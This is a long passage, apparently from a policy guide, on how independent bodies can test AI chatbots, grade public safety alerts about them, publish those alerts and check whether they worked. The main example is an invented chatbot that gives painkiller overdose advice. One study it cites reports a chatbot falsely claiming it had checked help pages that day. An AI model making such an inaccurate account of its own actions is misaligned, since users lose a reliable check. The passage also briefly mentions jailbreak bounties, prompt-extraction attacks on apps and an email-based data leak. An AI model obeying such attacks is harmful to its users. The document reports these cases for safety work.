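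Breaking a company's terms is not automatically a crime. The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits people from using a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access if they enter parts of the system that are off limits to them, but not merely by using their access for an improper purpose. The court did not decide whether a contract alone can put something off limits. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime.

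The legal risk is much greater for investigators who follow the traces an agent leaves. Reading a public log is usually safe, but if the log contains a password or access key, using it could be a crime, even if the investigator only wants to confirm the finding.

In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act adds another problem by prohibiting people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. In 2024 it denied one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

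Shira Perlmutter, then the head of the office, accepted that the subject was important. But according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201, and that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. An exemption would not, for instance, stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, had said it would support an exemption.

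The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security researchers, had wanted the office to confirm that common techniques for this research do not violate section 1201. It believes that the final rule did so despite the refusal, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round in June and issued its notice of proposed rules on 28 October. If this round takes as long as the last, a decision will come in about October 2027.

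Publishers also risk being sued for defamation, which broadly means making a false statement that damages the reputation of a person or company. In the United States, a company suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the statement was false. In England, the publisher has to prove that the statement was substantially true or rely on another defence, such as a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest. A for-profit company suing there must show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious financial loss.

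The outside body can use its saved conversations and the pharmacists' grades to defend a sentence such as "In our tests, the chatbot sometimes gave a dose above the packet limit", but it would struggle to defend "The chatbot is poisoning its users". Adding "a user says" does not remove the legal risk, because English law generally treats someone who repeats an allegation as if they had made it. Before mentioning the woman's stay in hospital, the outside body should see the hospital's letter and have a lawyer read the sentence.

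### Safe harbours and their gaps

Researchers could get some protection in 2026, but mostly for security work. The French entry in the table comes from HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. ANSSI is France's cybersecurity agency.

| Arrangement | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 | Anyone can report without an NDA, and publish once the timing is agreed | Other kinds of harm |
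| OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties | Permission for accepted participants to test, with possible payment | Publication without the company's consent |
| US Department of Justice policy of 2022 | Federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Lawsuits by companies, and prosecutions under state law |
| French law of 2016 | Protection for people who report vulnerabilities in good faith to ANSSI | Anyone who also reports to someone else |

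None of these protections clearly covers the pharmacist testing for wrong doses, because the flaw involves no attacker or security breach. The French condition is a particular problem for an alert service, because a researcher who told both ANSSI and the service about a vulnerability could lose the protection.

Longpre, Appel and their co-authors drafted wording that developers could adopt to fill part of the gap. A developer would publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a tester had broken them. This would be an improvement, particularly if the rules covered wrong medical advice as well as hacking. But the promise would bind only the developer that made it. The pharmacy chain would have to make its own, and neither promise would bind a prosecutor. The developer should also promise not to close an account because of a test that followed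 the rules, since the body could not keep asking its daily dosing questions without its accounts.

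## Choosing the level of warning and writing the alert

By Monday afternoon the outside body knows it will publish its warning about the painkiller answers at 10 am on Tuesday, but it still has to decide how strong the warning should be and what to write. Regulators in aviation and medicine grade their warnings so that people can tell a minor concern from an emergency. An alert service could do the same, though the Boeing 737 MAX case shows that even the highest grade of warning can fail.

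### Graded warnings in three fields

The FAA uses information bulletins for problems that it has not found to be unsafe. In March 2025 it asked aircraft operators and repair stations to report any trouble with unleaded fuel. The FAA's *Unleaded Fuel* (2025) states at the top, "This is information only. Recommendations aren't mandatory."

An airworthiness directive orders operators to correct a problem by a deadline, as the magazine *Airways* explains in an article about Boeing 757 cargo doors. According to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, the agency issues one only when a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. In an emergency, the FAA can make a directive effective on receipt, without first asking for public comment.

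A bulletin can concern a danger as serious as one covered by a directive. FAA guidance (2013) allows bulletins about unsafe conditions in amateur-built aircraft because the FAA won't issue a directive for an aircraft without an approved design. Models that people download and modify pose a similar problem because there may be no company to carry out an order. The grade of an alert should therefore depend on the danger and not on the issuer's legal powers, particularly if the issuer has none.

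The FDA's lightest warning is a safety communication, such as the one it issued about SGLT2 inhibitors in May 2015. If a drug carries a risk of death or serious injury, the FDA can require the manufacturer to print a boxed warning prominently in the prescribing information. The FDA also sorts recalls into three classes, with Class I the most serious.

England's National Patient Safety Alerts have only one grade, with a high threshold. A problem qualifies if it will more likely than not lead to at least one potentially avoidable death or disability in a year. NaPSAC, the committee that set this threshold, thought a very high number of alerts would distract hospitals from the greatest risks (*Summary criteria for the management and creation of National Patient Safety Alerts*, 2019). NHS England's safety team issued two alerts in 2024 and three in 2025 (*Our National Patient Safety Alerts*),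 though other bodies issue them too.

| Warning | Trigger | Who must act | By when | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA information bulletin | Usually a concern that the FAA has not found to be an unsafe condition | Operators and repair shops, if they choose | No legal deadline | No |
| FAA airworthiness directive | An unsafe condition that is likely in other products of the same design | Owners and operators | The deadline in the directive | Yes |
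| FAA emergency directive | An unsafe condition that needs urgent correction | Owners and operators | Effective on receipt; three days to comply in the 737 MAX case | Yes |
| FDA safety communication | New information about the risks of a product on sale | Doctors and patients, if they choose | No deadline | No |
| FDA boxed warning | A risk of death or serious injury | The manufacturer | Generally 30 days to propose new wording or object, once the FDA requires a change | For the manufacturer; doctors can still prescribe the drug |
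| FDA recall | Class I: a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. Class II: temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm. Class III: harm is unlikely | The company and its distributors | The dates in the recall plan | Usually not, but the FDA can order some recalls, including those of medical devices |
| National Patient Safety Alert | Probably at least one avoidable death or disability a year | Healthcare providers in England | The date in the alert | Yes; the Care Quality Commission, which inspects providers, can take action |

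Most of these warnings go to organisations whose staff have a duty to read them, but a chatbot alert has to work for members of the public with no such duty, like someone asking about a headache.

### The Boeing 737 MAX directive

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had overstated the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In response, software known as MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's approval.

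Nine days later the FAA sent operators *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018). They had three days to add a list of nine possible signs of trouble to the flight manual, including a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings. If the stabiliser (the part of the tail that helps control the nose) moved without a command and any of these signs appeared, pilots had to follow the existing "runaway stabilizer" procedure, which included switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

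The FAA acted quickly, identified the aircraft and gave an exact procedure. It also spelled out the danger, including "possible impact with terrain". But the directive did not name MCAS or explain how the software used the sensor. A note described only a computer command that could push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published by the committee's Democratic majority, says the FAA removed a mention of MCAS from a draft. Stephen Dickson, who later ran the FAA, told the committee that using the name, which was not in the pilots' manuals, could have confused crews in an emergency. The agency wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabiliser instead of trying to troubleshoot MCAS.

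That would justify keeping a cockpit checklist short, but pilots could read the directive on the ground, where they had time for an explanation. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive did not give pilots an adequate understanding of MCAS. In her view, the listed signs did not clearly indicate an MCAS failure, which also looked different from an ordinary runaway stabiliser. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training.

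One of the nine signs, an alert that the two angle sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. The directive covered this with the words "if the option is installed". Under pressure from airlines, Boeing sent its customers a description of MCAS on 10 November. Until then, most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of the system.

On 3 December FAA analysts estimated how many more crashes to expect. According to the House committee's report, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, with an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, if the directive stayed in force but nobody fixed MCAS. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the figure at 15.4 over about 45 years if the FAA and Boeing made no improvements after the first crash. By the committee's account, the FAA had calculated that its own warning would leave a serious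 risk in place.

The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. A rough calculation helps explain why. If the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. The fleet still had fewer than 400 aircraft, so the chance of a crash in the eight months before the expected fix was only about 3%.

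However, the analysts had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". If one pilot in ten failed, the chance of a crash before the fix would have been nearly one in four.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing total deaths to 346, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after this crash. Dickson later defended the decision not to ground it the previous December, when the agency had believed the directive was enough, Aerospace America reported.

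The directive had the strongest legal force available, but it required only a change to a manual. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) put the cost at $85 per aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) proposed replacing that directive with one that required new flight control software.

Nobody can be sure that naming MCAS would have prevented the second crash, but a warning should explain what is known about the cause when people need the explanation to recognise a failure or stop it. Someone taking painkillers can check the packet without knowing why the chatbot is wrong. But if the pharmacy's agent keeps reordering tablets because it misreads the order history, a customer who doesn't know this might cancel one order and assume the problem is over, while the agent places another.

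The case also suggests that when users have little chance of catching a failure, telling them to be careful is a poor substitute for telling them to stop using the product.

### Why existing scales do not fit

The usual severity score in software security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker would reach the system, how difficult the attack would be, and how much it would damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and services. CVSS suits a flaw like EchoLeak, where a malicious email could extract private files.

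The painkiller error involves no attacker, leaks no data and leaves the chatbot running. A scorer could argue that a wrong dose damages the integrity of information, but would have to invent an attacker to complete the rest of the form. The basic score also leaves out how many people use the product and how often it fails. The latest version lets scorers record a danger to human safety, but only by adding it to a score based on an attack.

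Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks has the same limitation, because it measures how much a jailbreak would help an attacker. The FDA's recall classes fit better, since they reflect severity, reversibility and probability. But they are for products that a company can remove or correct, and they have no separate criterion for whether a user would notice the fault.

England's threshold is too low to separate one serious chatbot flaw from another. The invented chatbot gives 2,000 wrong doses a day, or 730,000 a year. If all of these went to people in England, the flaw would meet the threshold even if only one wrong answer in a million led to an avoidable death or disability. Many flaws in popular chatbots would meet it too, so the threshold can help an issuer decide whether to issue an alert but not how strong to make it.

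### Three proposed levels

The levels below are a new proposal, made here for language models. No regulator or standards body has adopted them, and the cut-off figures are judgements. They apply once an expert has agreed that the flaw could do serious harm. Every alert starts at "Caution" and can rise for two reasons:

- It rises one level if the harm could be lasting, such as death, permanent injury or a loss that nobody can reverse.
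- It rises one level if the failure is common and most users would not notice it in time. "Common" means at least 100 harmful outputs a day, or at least one in every 100 relevant conversations.

A flaw that could kill several people in a single failure goes straight to "Stop".

| Level | Advice to users | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Keep using the product, but make the check described in the alert | A budgeting assistant sometimes pays a bill twice, but the customer gets a notification at once and can recover the money |
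| Warning | Avoid the affected feature if you can, and check every result if you can't | An office assistant permanently deletes the wrong file, about twice a day across 100,000 tasks |
| Stop | Do not use the product for the affected task | A chatbot gives too high a dose of a medicine |

The levels are words because a low number can mean either high or low severity. Class I is the FDA's most serious type of recall, whereas a CVSS score of 1 means a vulnerability is close to harmless.

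The painkiller flaw starts at "Caution". It rises to "Warning" because an overdose could do permanent damage, and then to "Stop" because the flaw produces far more than 100 wrong answers a day and few people would notice the mistake without checking the packet. Even with the lowest earlier estimate of exposure, 40,000 people a day, and the lowest failure rate in the measured range, 1.9%, there would be 760 wrong answers a day.

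The figure of 100 harmful outputs a day is open to challenge. It amounts to 36,500 a year, which would meet England's threshold if about one in 50,000 led to an avoidable death or disability. A daily count alone would also underrate a small product that fails often, even though its users are in as much danger as those of a famous chatbot. The alternative test of one conversation in 100 covers such products and also works when nobody outside the company knows how many people are exposed.

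The alert should describe the strength of the evidence separately from the warning level. If the level also reflected the evidence, a well-proven minor flaw and a doubtful but deadly one could get the same grade, and readers couldn't tell them apart. If most alerts are at "Stop", the service should raise its cut-offs before people start ignoring the alerts.

### What the alert should contain

Besides a headline and a date, a good alert has seven fields:

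- **What to do now:** an action that an ordinary reader can take today.
- **What happens:** the failure, in words a user would recognise.
- **Who is at risk:** the people who should act, including anyone who used the product before the alert.
- **Affected versions:** the product, the model version and the route of access, or the dates if nobody outside the company knows the version.
- **Confidence:** what the tests established and what remains unknown, including the cause.
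- **Developer's response:** whether the company accepts the finding, and what it has done.
- **Next update:** a date on which the service will publish again, even if nothing has changed.

The date on an alert matters more for a model than for an aircraft part. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include explicit conditions under which it remains valid.

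Here is the dosing alert. The product names, the medicine and the details are invented.

> **STOP: do not ask ExampleChat how much Exampol to take**
>
> Issued 10 am, 31 March 2026
>
> **What to do now:** Follow the packet. Adults should take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. If you have taken more, call NHS 111 now, even if you feel well.
>
> **What happens:** ExampleChat sometimes tells adults they can take twelve tablets a day.
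>
> **Who is at risk:** Anyone who has asked ExampleChat, or the assistant in the Example Pharmacy app, about Exampol since 24 February.
>
> **Affected versions:** ExampleChat 5.2 on the web, and the pharmacy assistant, which uses the same model. We have not tested other products that use it.
>
> **How sure we are:** We confirmed the fault in both products. ExampleChat gave too high a dose in 18 of 600 tests on 23–28 March. The fault appeared with an update on 24 February. We do not know why, or how many people it has affected.
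>
> **Company responses:** ExampleChat's developer has reproduced the fault and expects to fix it by 9 April. Example Pharmacy has turned off dose answers.
>
> **Next update:** 7 April.

The table explains the main choices.

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| The headline contains the product, the medicine and the advice | Many people will see only the headline, in a search result or a phone notification |
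| The correct dose comes before the wrong one | Someone who reads two lines and stops should remember "eight" |
| "Even if you feel well" | Some painkillers can do serious damage before a person feels ill |
| "18 of 600 tests" instead of a number of wrong answers a day | The team counted the 18 failures, whereas a daily number would also depend on an estimate of exposure |
| "We do not know why" | Readers learn that the cause is still unknown, and can't mistake silence for a complete explanation |
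| "Expects to fix it by 9 April" | This is the developer's forecast, which the service cannot guarantee |
| No mention of the woman in hospital | Her doctor has not confirmed the link, and the advice would be the same without her |

The service should check its advice before publishing it. NaPSAC requires issuers to consider whether an action is feasible, how well it would work, and whether it could have unintended consequences or put some groups at a disadvantage. An alert that only told people to distrust the chatbot might lead someone in pain to stop taking a medicine they need, so this one includes the correct dose. People who can't easily get to a pharmacy can use the phone number.

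NaPSAC also wants contact points ready before an alert worries the public. The service should therefore brief NHS 111 on Monday, so that its staff know about the problem when people call. NaPSAC found that even the most urgent past alerts seem to have involved some consultation, if only for a few hours. On Monday evening, a pharmacist and a few ordinary chatbot users could read the draft and explain in their own words what they would do. If one of them thinks only ExampleChat's paying customers are at risk, the service can still change the wording.

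### ECRI's warning about health chatbots

ECRI, an independent American nonprofit that works on patient safety, has already issued a prominent warning about chatbots and health. It put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its annual list of the ten most significant health technology hazards for 2026 (ECRI, *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). Wicklund (2026) reported on the list on 22 January.

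ECRI asked one chatbot whether a return electrode, a pad that carries current away from the body during electrical surgery, could go over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said it could, and following that advice would put the patient at risk of burns. ECRI's experts say chatbots have also suggested incorrect diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

ECRI advises users to learn the tools' limitations and always check a chatbot's information with a knowledgeable source. It recommends that health systems set up AI governance committees, train clinicians and carry out regular audits. The advice is sound and has a large potential audience. More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI analysis that ECRI cites.

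The announcement warns about a whole kind of product, so it can't serve as a safety alert. It lists well-known chatbots as examples but doesn't identify the one that gave the electrode advice, or its version, and it gives no failure rate. ECRI tested only general chatbots, not those designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. A patient who uses a specialist product can't tell from the tests whether it has the same faults. ECRI offers an executive brief for download, but only its members can read the full report, which contains the detailed steps for reducing the risk.

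NHS England separates these two kinds of warning. It handles familiar problems that have complex causes and no simple solution, such as falls or diagnostic errors, through long-term programmes rather than alerts. "Chatbots can be wrong about medicine" is a problem of that kind, while "ExampleChat 5.2 gives the wrong dose of Exampol" is specific enough for an alert. The general warning is still useful because it gives people a reason to check the packet before anyone has discovered the specific fault.

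### Getting the alert to users, deployers and regulators

The failure to communicate recalls of home diabetes devices is fourth on ECRI's list. Chatbot users are in a similar position, since most have no safety officer to pass on a warning.

The developer can reach them best. It could show a banner to everyone who asks about Exampol, and it could search its logs for people who asked after 24 February and message them directly. It would have to move quickly, because if it keeps conversations for only 30 days, by 31 March it will already have deleted those from the last days of February.

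If the developer refuses, the service can issue the alert through the press, patient groups and pharmacies. A notice beside the tablets would be especially useful because people would see it when buying the medicine, whichever chatbot they used.

Deployers need a separate message with a specific request. According to NHS England's *Introducing National Patient Safety Alerts*, before England changed its system, hospitals often circulated alerts to inform staff but didn't carry out the actions in them, and left junior staff to record the work as complete. Now a senior leader coordinates the work, and an executive must authorise recording it as complete.

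A third party can't impose this on the pharmacy chain, but it can ask the chain to name one senior person to receive alerts, and write to that person: "Please turn off dose answers about Exampol today and confirm by 5 pm." The public alert can then include the chain's answer, or the fact that it didn't give one. The service won't know every company that uses the model, so it should also ask the developer to forward the message to its business customers.

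The service should send regulators the alert with the full test record. The MHRA could warn pharmacists and doctors through its own channels, and a regulator with the right powers could order changes that the service can only request. The covering letter should state which facts the service has confirmed, because officials may repeat them, and officials have far more authority than a small nonprofit.

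### A copy that software can read

The service should also publish each alert as structured data, so that other organisations' software can find it and act on it. Software companies already do this for security flaws, using formats such as the Common Security Advisory Framework. A simple version of the dosing alert might look like this:

```json
{
  "alert_id": "2026-014",
  "status": "active",
  "level": "stop",
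  "products": ["ExampleChat 5.2 (web)", "Example Pharmacy assistant"],
  "affected_since": "2026-02-24",
  "task": "adult dose of Exampol",
  "tests": "ExampleChat: 18 failures in 600",
  "action": "turn off dose answers",
  "next_update": "2026-04-07",
  "recheck_by": "2026-04-14"
}
```

A deployer's software could check for new alerts every few minutes and compare the products they list with the models the deployer uses. A news site could display the alert's current status beside its story, so that someone who finds the article months later doesn't mistake an old warning for a new one.

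Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Automatic expiry is riskier for a warning. If the dosing alert disappeared on 14 April because nobody had repeated the tests, people could conclude that the chatbot was safe. After the "recheck_by" date, the status should change to "not recently checked", and only a new test should change it to "resolved".

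Automatic action also makes mistakes more serious. A forged alert or a mistyped version number could switch off a working service. The alert service should sign each file cryptographically so that recipients can check where it came from. Deployers could let their software turn off a narrow feature, such as answers about doses, but have a person decide whether to shut down the whole assistant.

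## Finding out whether the alert worked

On 9 April the developer of ExampleChat announces that it has fixed the Exampol answers. The outside body has a recheck due by 14 April, and also wants to know whether the alert it published on 31 March did any good. That could mean that the developer changed the chatbot, that users and deployers changed their behaviour, or that fewer people took too many tablets. One can happen without the others. For example, the chatbot could now give the right dose while someone who asked in March still takes twelve tablets a day.

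Of the 153 studies of drug warnings that Goedecke (2018) reviewed, 55% measured changes in drug use, but only 27% measured health outcomes. Few checked for unintended effects, such as patients switching to another drug.

| Outcome | What an outsider can measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changed the system | Wrong answers in a repeat of the original test, with extra wordings | A patch that covers only the questions in the original report |
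| Users and deployers changed what they do | Surveys of users; tests of the pharmacy's app; the number of dosing questions, if the developer shares it | A trend that began before the alert |
| Harm fell | Overdoses in hospital and poison-centre records | Publicity, which leads more patients to mention the chatbot |

### Repeating the test

From 10 to 13 April the team repeats its 600 trials on the public website, with the same twelve wordings and blind grading. It finds no wrong doses, compared with 18 failures in the original test. This is strong evidence that the chatbot has changed.

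But 600 correct answers in a row are still consistent with a true error rate near 0.5%. The outside body's highest estimate is that users ask 200,000 dosing questions a day. At that volume, the model could give up to 1,000 wrong answers a day, compared with about 6,000 before the fix. The developer has probably removed most of the errors, but 1,000 wrong answers a day would still justify a warning.

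The overall rate also obscures the result for the riskiest wording, the brand name with "toothache", which the team tried only 50 times. All 50 answers were correct, but the failure rate for that wording could still be as high as about 6%. Another 250 correct answers, a little over four hours' work, would lower that limit to 1%. If the body and the developer had agreed to count the problem as fixed after 3,000 clean trials, meeting that standard would lower the overall limit to 200 wrong answers a day at the same exposure.

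Every trial needs a new conversation, because a chatbot that admits a mistake may repeat it to the next person. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), every model acknowledged the harm in its answer when someone corrected it in the same conversation. In new conversations, the four models that had seldom refused the study's prompts still refused at most 1% of the time. This second result is partly inferred from the assumption that separate conversations don't affect one another, which is reasonable for a chatbot with saved memories switched off.

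A jump in refusals would be a bad sign, since a developer could stop the wrong answers by making the chatbot decline every question about Exampol. The pharmacist should also ask about children's doses, in case a crude repair has made the chatbot answer "eight" for everyone.

### Questions the developer has not seen

A developer can fix the answers to the reported questions without fixing the underlying fault. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the automatic summaries above its search results, gave misleading health information. One summary listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Google removed the summaries for two of the searches, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". But according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’*,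 people who typed "lft reference range" still got a summary.

Those reworded searches stopped producing summaries within hours of the newspaper's follow-up article, according to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) reported that summaries about cancer and mental health remained. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust complained that Google could switch off the summary for a single search without tackling the larger problem.

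Google never accepted that the summaries were generally wrong. It said its clinicians had found that, in many instances, the information was not inaccurate. A retest could confirm that a summary had disappeared, but only a liver specialist could judge whether it had been wrong. The retest would also need more than one search, because the same query could produce different summaries at different times, as Search Engine Journal reported.

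To catch a narrow patch, the outside body needs questions that it tested before the fix and didn't send to the developer. If it writes new ones only afterwards, it can't know whether the old version would have failed them. In the dosing case, the team could put twelve extra wordings through 600 trials in March and keep them out of its report. The April results might then look like this:

| Wordings | Wrong answers before the fix | Wrong answers after the fix |
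|---|---|---|
| The twelve in the report to the developer | 18 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| The twelve that the team kept back | 16 of 600 | 13 of 600 |

In that case the developer has patched the reported questions but left most of the flaw in place, so the alert should stay in force. If the result were 0 of 600 for both sets, the team would have 1,200 trials without a failure and much better grounds for saying the flaw was fixed.

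The questions the team keeps back are never completely secret, since the developer's logs contain everything that testers type. To prove that a flaw remains, the team will also have to hand over some of these questions and write replacements.

### Whether naming a company leads to repairs

Early evidence that publicly naming companies can prompt them to fix their products comes from face analysis software. The Gender Shades audit tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii identified people in photographs as men or women. All three were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The auditors sent the companies their results privately in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

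Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August. All three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft had cut the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates from 20.8 points to 1.5, while IBM's gap was still 16.7.

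They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Nobody had tested these two with the same photographs in 2017, so they might have been improving too, and the study can't show that companies improve only when someone names them. Buolamwini, who had led the original audit, also worked on this one, and five companies are a small sample. The study is still encouraging, particularly because the auditors named several competitors at once, so none could easily leave the problem to the others.

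IBM's figures also show why an outsider should do the retest. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only results with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 16.97%.

Developers of language models have responded unevenly to outside findings. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw that could let an eavesdropper infer the subject of an encrypted conversation. The researchers privately told 28 providers about it in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral AI, xAI and Microsoft had put defences in place. Other providers declined to, and several never replied despite repeated messages.

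A vendor's written policy is a poor guide to how it will react to an alert. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) counted 115 vendors that had not updated their disclosure policies to cover AI flaws. Cursor was one of them, but it had fixed such flaws in its product. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers that listen to outside testers often dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for acting on it.

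Deployers sometimes act faster. In May 2023, the union representing helpline staff at America's National Eating Disorders Association publicly warned against replacing them with Tessa, the association's chatbot. The association suspended Tessa four days later, after reports that it had given weight-loss advice, according to *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025). Those reports probably influenced the decision more than the union's warning did.

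Contacting developers directly can also work. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes how researchers told 368 app developers that users could extract their apps' hidden instructions. Some developers removed personal information, and the developer of a popular travel app cancelled an access key that users could have stolen. The platforms hosting the apps acknowledged the reports, but the researchers were still waiting to hear about fixes.

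None of these cases separates the effect of publicity from the effect of a private report. In the dosing example, the developer promised a fix on Monday, before the alert came out on Tuesday, so the outside body shouldn't credit the alert with the repair. It can publish the dates, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a central organisation to do for jailbreaks. In the dosing example, the developer announced a fix ten days after the private report, and outsiders finished their first check four days after that. With enough cases, the outside body could see whether developers repair flaws faster when it publishes early.

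### How far people change what they do

Page views would show how many people opened the alert, but not whether they stopped asking ExampleChat about Exampol. For better evidence, the outside body might randomly split 1,000 chatbot users into two equal groups, and ask one how they would find the right dose of Exampol and the other how they would find the right dose of a different painkiller. If 60% of the Exampol group and 50% of the other group named the packet or a pharmacist, the difference would be ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16. The alert would then probably have changed what people intend to do. The survey could underestimate the effect if the alert made readers more careful about all medicines.

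An evaluation of the alert should also cover how people check the chatbot's answers. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), researchers showed users warnings during their conversations with a chatbot. One participant, warned that some marketplace fees might be out of date, asked the same chatbot whether they were current. It replied that it had checked the marketplace's help pages that day, though it had no way to do so. An ExampleChat user who checks a dose by asking ExampleChat again may become more confident in a wrong answer.

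Medicine has much better data, because prescription records show what doctors did before and after a warning. In *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (2022), Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues studied 24 warnings from Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States. For each drug, they projected the trend in use from the two years before the warning and compared it with actual use in the 11 months after. They then subtracted the change in a comparison group, usually a country that had issued no such warning.

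For the 20 warnings without advice about doses, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.83% (95% confidence interval 0.73% to 10.93%). Only four warnings concerned doses, and the estimate for those ranged from a 17% fall to a 13% rise, so the effect of dose warnings, which is the question most relevant to the Exampol alert, remains unclear.

An average also hides large differences between warnings. Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey (2012) reviewed research on the FDA's warnings and found that some had strong, immediate effects, while many had delayed effects or none.

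*Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out that simple before-and-after comparisons may overstate what a warning achieved. For example, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, Canadian prescriptions of a group of diabetes medicines containing rosiglitazone dropped sharply between May and October 2007, before the official warning in November. In a study comparing only the years before and after the warning, a fall that was already under way would have looked like its effect. The Exampol alert has a similar problem if a newspaper ran the woman's story a week earlier.

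The evidence is mixed on whether warnings work better when they tell readers what to do. Morrow and colleagues cite a British review in which prescribing changed by 34% after warnings that restricted a drug's use, but by 11% after warnings that only asked doctors to be aware of a risk. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) compared two British warnings about antipsychotics for people with dementia, and its findings also favour stating the expected action. But Morrow and colleagues found no significant difference between warnings with and without explicit prescribing advice. Alert writers should still state the action they want, but shouldn't count on most readers taking it.

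Warnings also tend to affect people outside the group at risk. Use of the diabetes drug pioglitazone fell substantially in Australia and Britain after both countries warned that it might cause bladder cancer. But *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories* (Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues) found that use did not fall more among the patients the warnings had singled out. The Exampol alert could likewise put many people off ExampleChat altogether and still fail to reach someone who asked it about Exampol in March.

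Effects can also fade. In the Spanish region of Valencia, officials tried to reduce prescriptions of fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for pain not caused by cancer. Prescriptions fell steadily while doctors had to meet extra requirements, then gradually rose again once the requirements ended, according to *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl*. A national safety warning seems to have had little effect. Turning off dose answers may therefore protect the pharmacy's customers for longer than advice they read once.

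### When people stop paying attention

Software in hospitals and surgeries often interrupts doctors with a warning when they prescribe a risky drug or combination. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. This is the usual evidence for alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings start to dismiss them without reading them. But some overrides were sensible. A doctor may already know that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble.

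Alerts can still improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found a significant benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs, so again the better studies found a benefit less often. Of the 69 studies, 58 didn't report whether patients' health improved. One trial ended early because of unintended consequences.

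The dozens of pop-ups a doctor sees in a shift are more like a banner that ExampleChat's developer could show to people who ask about Exampol than like an alert that a chatbot user reads on a news site. If the developer put the same banner on every medical answer, many users would soon ignore it. The developer could measure this by comparing how often people open the banner in its first week and in its tenth.

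### Whether harm fell

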